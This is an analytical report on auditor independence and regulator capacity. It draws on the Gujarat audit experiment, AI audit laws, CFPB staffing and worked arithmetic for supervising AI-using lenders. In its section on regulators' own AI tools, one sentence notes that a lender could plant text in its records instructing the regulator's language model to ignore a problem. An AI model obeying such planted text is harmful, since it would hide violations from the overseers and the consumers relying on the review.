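Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, measured how auditors' ties to suppliers affect what they report. They analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all done by one large auditing company. Auditors reported 6.5 violations per audit on average. Teams that included someone who had audited the same supplier before reported 4 percent fewer. Auditors also reported 8 percent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit, instead of the brand that bought its goods.

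The study compared different audits of the same supplier, so these results don't simply reflect better factories choosing to pay for their own audits. It also adjusted for the tendency of suppliers to improve from one audit to the next. But it had no independent measure of the true number of violations. A returning auditor might overlook problems out of friendliness, or keep checking the same things and miss new ones. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more training courses also reported about one more violation.

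The reduction may be larger than 8 percent elsewhere, because all these auditors worked for one large company that had a reputation to protect among the brands that relied on its reports. Short and Toffel's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, a review of the wider research, reports that auditors tend to be more lenient when they could sell the firm other services. An auditor of AI systems who also hoped to sell a lender a monitoring product would have the same conflict of interest.

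### The Gujarat experiment

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, and the result was much worse than an 8 percent reduction. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested another way of organising the audits.

Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to send the regulator an audit every year. Auditors visited three times a year to measure pollution. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

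The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the results.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned without notice to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
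- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' readings earned more. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked plants under the old system. For particles in the air, auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors had placed 73 percent of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the engineers found only 19 percent in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, presumably because it was cheaper to invent an unremarkable number than to measure a very low one. Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported that a plant was within the limit in about 29 percent of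 readings.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Auditors still placed 39 percent of plants just below the limit for particles, compared with 14 percent in the engineers' readings.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at plants where the new rules applied. Better auditors therefore don't explain the improvement. Extra income from the new system doesn't explain it either, because a firm could have spent that money on better work at every plant it audited.

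The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants improved most, but the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few plants with extreme readings, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings.

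Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that each change depends on the others. A higher fee alone would not stop an auditor from accepting a bribe, and if re-checks were the only change, auditors would still compete for business from plants that wanted a lenient auditor.

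Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that Gujarat later changed its audit scheme to reduce conflicts of interest. India's national audit rules of 2025 bar auditors from having financial ties to the firms they audit, but leave payment to later guidelines. LiveLaw's *Green Audits* says the rules provide for assigning auditors randomly, but Mongabay India says companies can also hire auditors themselves, so random assignment may not apply to every audit.

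### Who chooses and pays auditors of AI

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require a *skilled person* review, in which an independent expert investigates part of a financial firm's business and reports to the regulator. Either the FCA or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays. The FCA could use this power to find out whether a lender's staff really read refusals, without training its own specialists in the lender's software. The expert may want other work from the lender or its competitors, so the FCA has good reason to appoint the expert itself in a serious case.

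New York City's hiring law gives employers much more control. The employer or its software vendor chooses and pays the bias auditor, and the city does not routinely repeat the calculations. The law requires the auditor to be independent, but as in Gujarat, that requirement does not stop a client from looking for a more lenient auditor the next year.

Most newer audit duties concern companies that build AI. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) review the American laws in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual audits. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but the law does not specify who will certify them. California will recognise qualified verification organisations and register AI auditors, but its recognition scheme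 does not require any developer or deployer to use a recognised organisation. Connecticut has a voluntary pilot with up to five approved organisations, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Are deployers covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Central fund | Independent engineers, for 20 percent of readings | Not an AI scheme |
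| UK skilled person reviews | FCA or the firm | The firm | FCA, which receives the report | Financial firms only |
| New York City bias audits | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | Nobody routinely | Employers with a covered tool |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | No body named to certify auditors | No |
| Connecticut pilot | Company, from an approved list | Probably the company | State approves the organisations | Possibly, if they volunteer |

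None of the AI schemes combines random assignment, payment from a common fund and unannounced re-checks. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar scheme. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and an administrator they do not control would select and pay the evaluators. A separate body would review randomly chosen evaluations, important ones and those that drew credible complaints. Some of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI and might benefit from such a scheme, but the Gujarat results support its main features.

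They also object that the current laws focus on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. An audit done before a model's release cannot show whether a bank's clerks read the model's recommendations two years later. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each audit finding to a particular version, use and setting, so that a deployer could not present the model provider's certificate as proof of its own good practice.

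Private auditors may not suit every case. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit systems in high-risk industries. Public officials tended to do more of the work where potential harm was severe, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive or claims were expensive to verify. In aviation, officials helped to design the audits, collect evidence and judge it, while private firms did most of the checking of radio devices. The study did not measure whether officials or private auditors did the work better. There are far too many AI deployers for officials to audit them all directly, but the study suggests a sensible division of the work. Private auditors could do most of the audits, while officials re-check a sample and handle the most dangerous uses themselves.

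Large auditing companies could still turn the work into a routine. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warn in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that under EU and UK online platform laws, ambitious methods may give way to standard procedures, layers of subcontractors and tight deadlines. An auditor working this way might pass the lender simply because the lender has a review policy.

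### Copying Gujarat for lenders

A financial regulator could have each lender pay into a fund, then draw an auditor at random from those qualified to examine credit models. The auditor would trace 200 refusals from the applicant's form to the final letter, and officials would repeat the trace for 40 of them. This re-check would be fairer than the one in Gujarat, where a plant's emissions could change in the days between two visits. A stored decision doesn't change, so if the auditor and the official disagree, one of them has probably made a mistake. Both should also check the log of decisions against the provider's copies, in case somebody altered it.

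A deployer may be unable to supply everything the auditor needs. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditors complete and credible data on time, which delayed later audits. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require developers to share information with auditors of deployed systems. They would also let an auditor formally conclude that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company could not get a better result by withholding records.

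Honest reports also need to have consequences. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the audited plants in the year before the experiment, so plant owners had good reason to fear an accurate reading. New York's hiring law sets no minimum impact ratio, so better auditors there would produce more accurate numbers but might not change how many employers use biased tools.

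An auditor can report only on firms that submit to an audit. Between 26 and 36 percent of the plants in each group filed no report in a given year, despite the threat of closure, and the new system did not significantly change that share. Some were exempt or had closed, while others chose to risk the penalty. A regulator that assigns auditors to lenders would still have to send its own inspectors to lenders that refuse to admit the auditors.

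## What a regulator's staff and budget allow

Inspectors who spend weeks at a lender that has turned its auditor away can't use that time to read decision logs or follow up complaints. New York City's enforcement agency said it mostly waited for complaints about hiring tools because its resources were limited, and larger regulators have to make similar choices.

### How many people do the work

The CFPB, whose examiners had tested lenders' scoring models, has since lost much of its staff. It had 1,748 employees in January 2025 and 1,069 in July 2026, according to Government Accountability Office (GAO) figures quoted in *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* (Legum, Crosby and Sims, 2026). GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 2026) that the CFPB closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations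 and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases because they did not fit its new priorities. It has since started one enforcement case, compared with between 8 and 56 in earlier years.

The administration wants to cut the CFPB's workforce further, to 556. A judge has put the layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

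Staff losses don't fully explain the fall in examinations. The CFPB selected about 70 companies for examination in 2026, half the usual number, as Gillison (2026), in *US consumer watchdog examiners adopt lighter touch amid pressure and threats*, reports. That is one company for every 15 employees, compared with roughly one for every 12 or 13 before the cuts. (Most employees in either period were not examiners.)

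More than half of the examinations in spring 2026 ended in an "expedited review", meaning examiners found at most minor lapses. Such outcomes used to be rare, since the CFPB tries to pick the companies that pose the highest risk to consumers. Three people with knowledge of the matter told Gillison that the agency's leaders had made clear that thorough scrutiny was unwelcome. A former CFPB lawyer suggested that either the leaders had picked the wrong companies or they were telling staff to back off. The agency did not comment, but the administration says that financial oversight had become too onerous and was hurting lending.

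If examiners look less hard, they find fewer violators even when the number of violators hasn't changed. Someone who saw only the results might wrongly conclude that lenders were behaving better.

Even GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has struggled to find out what the CFPB now does. According to GAO, the CFPB declined to meet its auditors for an earlier review, citing litigation. For the December review, the CFPB answered many questions, but not those about trends in its supervision. It also did not answer questions about how it maintains and analyses complaint data, which its general counsel called a "non-existent issue", according to FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026).

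The agency plans to let states supervise more lenders where the states have "ample authority", but it has not defined the phrase, so outsiders cannot tell which lenders no longer have a federal examiner.

The FTC has a similar number of people to police most of the US economy, a much larger job. It had about 1,200 employees in spring 2025, and its chair was aiming to cut that to about 1,100. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority had roughly 5,000 employees for about 42,000 firms in 2025, or one for every eight firms. That is a generous ratio by comparison, but many of those employees license firms, write rules or run computer systems.

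The EU's AI Act requires each member country to give its market surveillance authorities adequate money and enough staff who understand AI and the relevant law. Countries must report to the European Commission on these resources every two years, but the Act sets no minimum. If a financial supervisor takes on this role, its total headcount is a poor guide to how many people can inspect a credit model, because the same specialists may also have to check whether banks hold enough capital.

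### When the Federal Reserve checked less

When a regulator does less, it also finds out less, which makes the effects hard to measure. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti, 2024) avoids this problem by using stock prices and company accounts.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the holding companies that own most American banks. Between visits, its staff conduct *off-site surveillance*, checking and comparing the companies' financial reports for signs of trouble. Until 2006, holding companies with more than $150 million in assets had to file detailed reports every quarter. The Federal Reserve then raised the threshold to $500 million, and about 1,400 companies stopped filing. The two groups in which supervisors compared small holding companies together shrank from 1,425 companies to 172, according to a 2019 draft of Bisetti's study.

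Bisetti compared 91 listed companies that fell below the new threshold with 97 slightly larger ones that had to keep reporting:

effect = change at the exempt companies − change at the others

Comparing the two groups removes anything that affected both equally, such as a rise in all bank shares. Companies couldn't have shrunk to qualify, because the exemption depended on their size in June 2005 and the Federal Reserve first proposed it that November. The effect disappeared when Bisetti repeated the comparison with made-up thresholds and dates.

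The exempt companies' stock market value fell by about 7 percent relative to the book value of their equity, or $4 million for the average company. Tobin's q, a broader measure that compares the market value of all a bank's assets with their book value, fell by 1 percent. The companies spent 25 percent more on auditors, consultants and other professionals, or about $43,000 more a quarter. Shareholders seem to have paid for some of the checking that the Federal Reserve had stopped doing.

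Bisetti also looked for *earnings management*, in which a company adjusts its accounts to make its profits look better. Banks set money aside for loans they expect to go bad, and a bank that sets aside too little reports a higher profit. Bisetti used facts such as each bank's unpaid loans to predict how much it would set aside, then measured how far the actual amount fell short. Between 2006 and 2014, the unexplained shortfalls were about a quarter of a standard deviation larger at banks whose parent companies were just below the threshold. The difference roughly doubled during the financial crisis, when banks had more bad news to hide.

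A manager may know something about the loans that the formula omits, so an unexplained shortfall doesn't prove deception. But there is no obvious innocent reason for such shortfalls to be larger just below a reporting threshold. Losing a second checker seems to have mattered even though the banks themselves still reported to their own regulators.

The fall in market value is weaker evidence about hidden conduct because it shows what investors thought the companies were worth. A lender that illegally overcharges customers may be worth more to shareholders until somebody catches it. The study supports the idea that managers report less accurately when fewer people check. But it did not examine how banks treated customers, so a regulator could not use it to predict how many lenders would stop reading refusals if examinations ended.

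### A year's work for twenty people

Suppose a regulator has a unit of 20 people to supervise 1,000 lenders that use AI. Each person has 200 working days a year after holidays and training, so the unit has 4,000. (All figures about this unit and these lenders are invented.)

| Work | Firms | Days each | Total days | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undercover tests | 300 | 3 | 900 | What an applicant sees, such as how fast a refusal arrives |
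| Information orders | 100 | 8 | 800 | Logs, settings and review times, as firms supply them |
| Examinations | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | Whether the records are true and what staff actually do |
| Leads and follow-up | As they arise | Varies | 500 | What customers and employees know, and whether firms fixed earlier problems |

An examination takes three people four weeks. At 30 examinations a year, the unit would need 33 years to examine every lender once, so it has to use the cheaper methods to choose which lenders to examine.

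Suppose that, as in the earlier lending market, 100 of the lenders falsely report that staff review every refusal. The unit picks 300 lenders at random. Its testers apply late at night for loans they won't get, and flag any lender that refuses them within minutes. The sample contains about 30 offenders, and the tests flag 24 of them. The other 6 hold their refusal letters until morning. The tests also flag 27 of the 270 honest lenders, perhaps because those 27 have staff working at night. Fewer than half of the 51 flags are correct.

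The unit sends information orders to those 51 lenders, to the 20 providers that supply the whole market, and to 29 lenders that it has not tested. It uses the logs and staff rotas to clear 21 of the 27 honest lenders. It also finds about 3 new offenders among the untested lenders. That leaves 33 lenders under suspicion, of which 27 are offenders.

The unit can't examine all 33, and it should keep about 5 of its 30 examinations for lenders that passed the test, to learn what the test misses. With the other 25 it would confirm about 20 offenders, assuming that examiners recognise every offender they visit. After a year's work by 20 people, about 80 of the 100 offenders could still carry on.

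The tests can also show how common the practice is. They flagged 17 percent of a random sample. If the unit knows that its tests flag 80 percent of offenders and 10 percent of honest lenders, it can estimate the true rate:

(0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

The margin of error is about 6 points, the same as for 100 flawless examinations. Those examinations would have taken 6,000 days, more than the unit has, while the tests took 900. But the unit can know the 80 and the 10 percent only if examiners have visited enough lenders of both kinds to see how often the tests were wrong. At five visits a year to lenders that passed, this will take a long time, and the lenders may change their systems in the meantime.

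### What goes first

Now suppose the unit loses ten people. Its managers could halve everything, or they could drop the examinations, which use up the most days.

| | Full staff | Everything halved | No examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercover tests | 300 | 150 | 300 |
| Information orders | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Examinations | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Days for leads and follow-up | 500 | 250 | 500 |
| Total checks | 430 | 215 | 375 |
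| Offenders confirmed on site | About 20 | About 10 | 0 |

If the regulator's annual report counts checks, dropping the examinations looks much better than halving everything, because the unit still carries out 87 percent as many checks with half the staff. But it would end the year with about 30 lenders under suspicion and no staff to visit them. Most of those lenders would probably reply that their employees read quickly. Testing them again the next year could strengthen the unit's suspicion but not resolve it.

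Some of those lenders would reveal the problem in their answers, for example by sending a log that shows a clerk confirming 240 refusals in one minute. Tests can also prove a violation on their own when customers can see it, as with a chatbot that never mentions refunds. But tests are wasted when they can only raise a suspicion about what happens inside the firm, as they do here. Lenders would also learn that a bad test result leads only to a letter.

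If the unit halves everything, it will have 250 days for leads, but the number of complaints won't fall by half, so it will leave many unread or close them by accepting the firm's account. It might do better to protect the examinations and the days for leads, and run fewer random tests. It would then know less about how common the practice is, but that matters less in a year when it can't deal with the offenders it already knows about.

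Cuts to specialist staff are harder to absorb. If a unit has two engineers who can re-run a credit model and one leaves, it can't run two such examinations at once, and if the other falls ill it can't run any. Managers who cut staff by not replacing people who resign can't choose whom they lose, and engineers are likely to have better-paid offers elsewhere.

### Sharing specialists

Several regulators could share a team of engineers. If five agencies employ two engineers each, none of them could inspect a provider with a complicated system alone, but a shared team of ten could send six people to that provider for a month.

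The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* surveyed 130 central banks and financial regulators, and 47 percent named a lack of talent as an obstacle to using AI themselves. Nearly as many named technology and infrastructure. The question was about their own use of AI, but people who can build AI systems are often the ones who can inspect them.

Sharing a team of engineers among agencies has drawbacks. After a scandal, every agency may want the engineers in the same month. Secrecy rules may stop a bank examiner from showing a lender's files to another agency's engineer. And an engineer who works in a different industry each month may find that two groups have different refusal rates without knowing whether lending law allows the difference.

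A partner agency can also withdraw from joint work. The CFPB used to conduct joint examinations with groups of states, but GAO reports that it has stopped. Any states that relied on its data scientists would have to find their own. A written agreement with a notice period would at least give the other agencies time to hire.

### Inspecting the provider once

In the example, 20 providers supply all 1,000 lenders. The unit could examine every provider in 1,200 days, while examining every lender would take 60,000 days, or all of the unit's time for 15 years. By examining providers, the unit would need to find a faulty default setting only once, rather than at each lender that uses it.

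Real markets may be concentrated too. Among the financial firms in the Cambridge survey, 76 percent used models from OpenAI, and the three largest cloud companies served more than 80 percent. The researchers distributed the survey through partner organisations, so the firms that replied may not be typical. The figures also concern general-purpose models and computing services. A regulator that inspected OpenAI would learn little about a lender's credit score, which may come from a much smaller company.

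A provider still can't show examiners whether a lender's clerks read the files. The unit could therefore examine providers for faults that their customers share, and use the results to shorten its visits to lenders. Examiners who already know where a product stores review times might need 40 days at a lender instead of 60, which would let the unit do 45 examinations instead of 30.

The regulator also needs authority over the provider. US bank regulators have some, but Foodinho told Italian inspectors that they had none over its Spanish parent company. Firms and regulators also disagree about who should answer for a fault. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 38 percent of regulators put the main responsibility on the financial firm that uses the system, but only 18 percent of the firms did. If a regulator concentrates on providers, lenders may conclude that they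 are not responsible for the software they use.

### Charging the industry

A regulator can also ask the firms it supervises to pay for more inspectors. The Financial Conduct Authority raises its money this way, so it does not depend on a yearly vote in Parliament.

Suppose the 20-person unit costs £2.4 million a year. If 1,000 lenders split this equally, each would pay £2,400. That is £12 per application for a lender with 200 applications a year, and about a penny for one with 200,000. A charge per application is fairer. If the lenders receive 6 million applications a year between them, the charge would be 40p, which they will probably pass on to borrowers.

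The regulator should charge every lender, whether or not it uses AI. If only registered AI users paid, a lender could save money by falsely reporting that it uses no AI, which would leave the regulator's list of AI users incomplete.

Less supervision can cost firms money, which partly answers the objection industry will raise about the cost of supervision. The exempt companies in Bisetti's study spent roughly $170,000 more a year on professional fees. But these were listed companies whose shareholders wanted reliable accounts, and a small private lender might do without the checks.

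Fees can make a regulator reluctant to upset the firms that pay most, although a compulsory fee gives those firms much less influence than they have over an auditor they can replace. Secure funding doesn't guarantee that a regulator will spend it on inspectors. The CFPB is funded by the Federal Reserve instead of an annual vote in Congress, but it still lost almost 40 percent of its staff under leaders who wanted a smaller agency.

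### Regulators' own use of AI

Regulators could use software to review records that their staff have no time to read, but most have been slower to adopt AI than the firms they supervise. In the Cambridge survey, published in April 2026, 20 percent of regulators reported advanced use of AI, compared with 40 percent of financial firms. Almost half of the regulators were still exploring it or did not use it. Supervisory uses were the most common, with 31 percent of regulators testing or using AI to watch markets and detect misconduct, and 25 percent for consumer protection. These shares may have risen since. Devdiscourse's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*, a news report on the survey, adds that regulators lack data on emerging harms, a gap that better software won't fill unless someone collects the data.

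Seventy percent of the regulators surveyed named fabricated or unreliable output among the main risks of AI in finance. The question was about the industry, and the survey does not measure how often regulators' own tools make mistakes. A hypothetical example shows why regulators would need to know that.

Suppose the unit orders 100,000 chatbot conversations from lenders, and 1,000 of them contain a violation. A person needs five minutes to read each one, so reading them all would take about 1,100 working days. The unit has a language model read them instead. It finds 900 of the 1,000 violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 99,000 conversations:

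correct flags / all flags = 900 / (900 + 4,950) ≈ 0.15

Staff can check the 5,850 flagged conversations in about 65 days. Flagging saves them a lot of time, even though 85 percent of the flags are wrong. If staff skipped the check, they would accuse lenders of nearly 5,000 violations that never happened.

The 100 missed violations are harder to deal with because nobody has a reason to look at those conversations. They may also have something in common. If the model misreads customers who write poor English, for example, the unit could clear a lender that treats those customers badly. Staff should read a random sample of the conversations that the model did not flag. Reading a thousand would take 11 more days. If they found no violations, the rule of thumb for zero findings would put the share of unflagged conversations that contain violations below 0.3 percent, or about 280 conversations.

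The regulator may also use the same model as the firm it is checking. In the Cambridge survey, 48 percent of regulators and 76 percent of firms used OpenAI's models. If a lender's chatbot gets a legal rule wrong, a regulator's tool built on the same model might make the same error and fail to flag it. A second model from another company would help, as would a written standard defining exactly what counts as a violation. A firm could also plant text in its records that instructs the model to ignore a problem.

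An examiner should check the model's summary of a case against the original record before accusing anyone, since a lender will quickly find any invented detail and use it to discredit the rest. Examiners with a long queue of flags will be tempted to confirm them in bulk. The unit can measure this by slipping conversations it knows are harmless into the queue and counting how many the examiners confirm as violations.

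A regulator that collects so many records also has to protect them. In October 2026 a federal audit found that the CFPB had not promptly fixed serious security weaknesses or consistently tracked the data it held, according to Law360's *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures*. The audit also found that staff losses had made the agency's systems harder to protect. Lenders could reasonably cite such findings to object to handing over applicants' files.

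Besides reading records, software can run undercover tests. Suppose it cuts each test from three days to one, which is more realistic for chatbots than for loan applications. The unit could then test 900 lenders instead of 300 in the same time. It would get about 150 flags, more than it could follow up with orders, and its 30 examinations would still confirm about 20 offenders. If the unit instead kept to 300 tests, it could spend the 600 days saved on ten more examinations, which would let it visit all 33 suspicious lenders and confirm about 27 offenders.

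The unit could go further and replace visits with software that analyses lenders' reports. Bisetti warns that off-site surveillance may not be an effective substitute for on-site inspection, although the study did not compare the two directly. Even a thorough analysis of a decision log can show only that a clerk had a file open, not that anyone read it.
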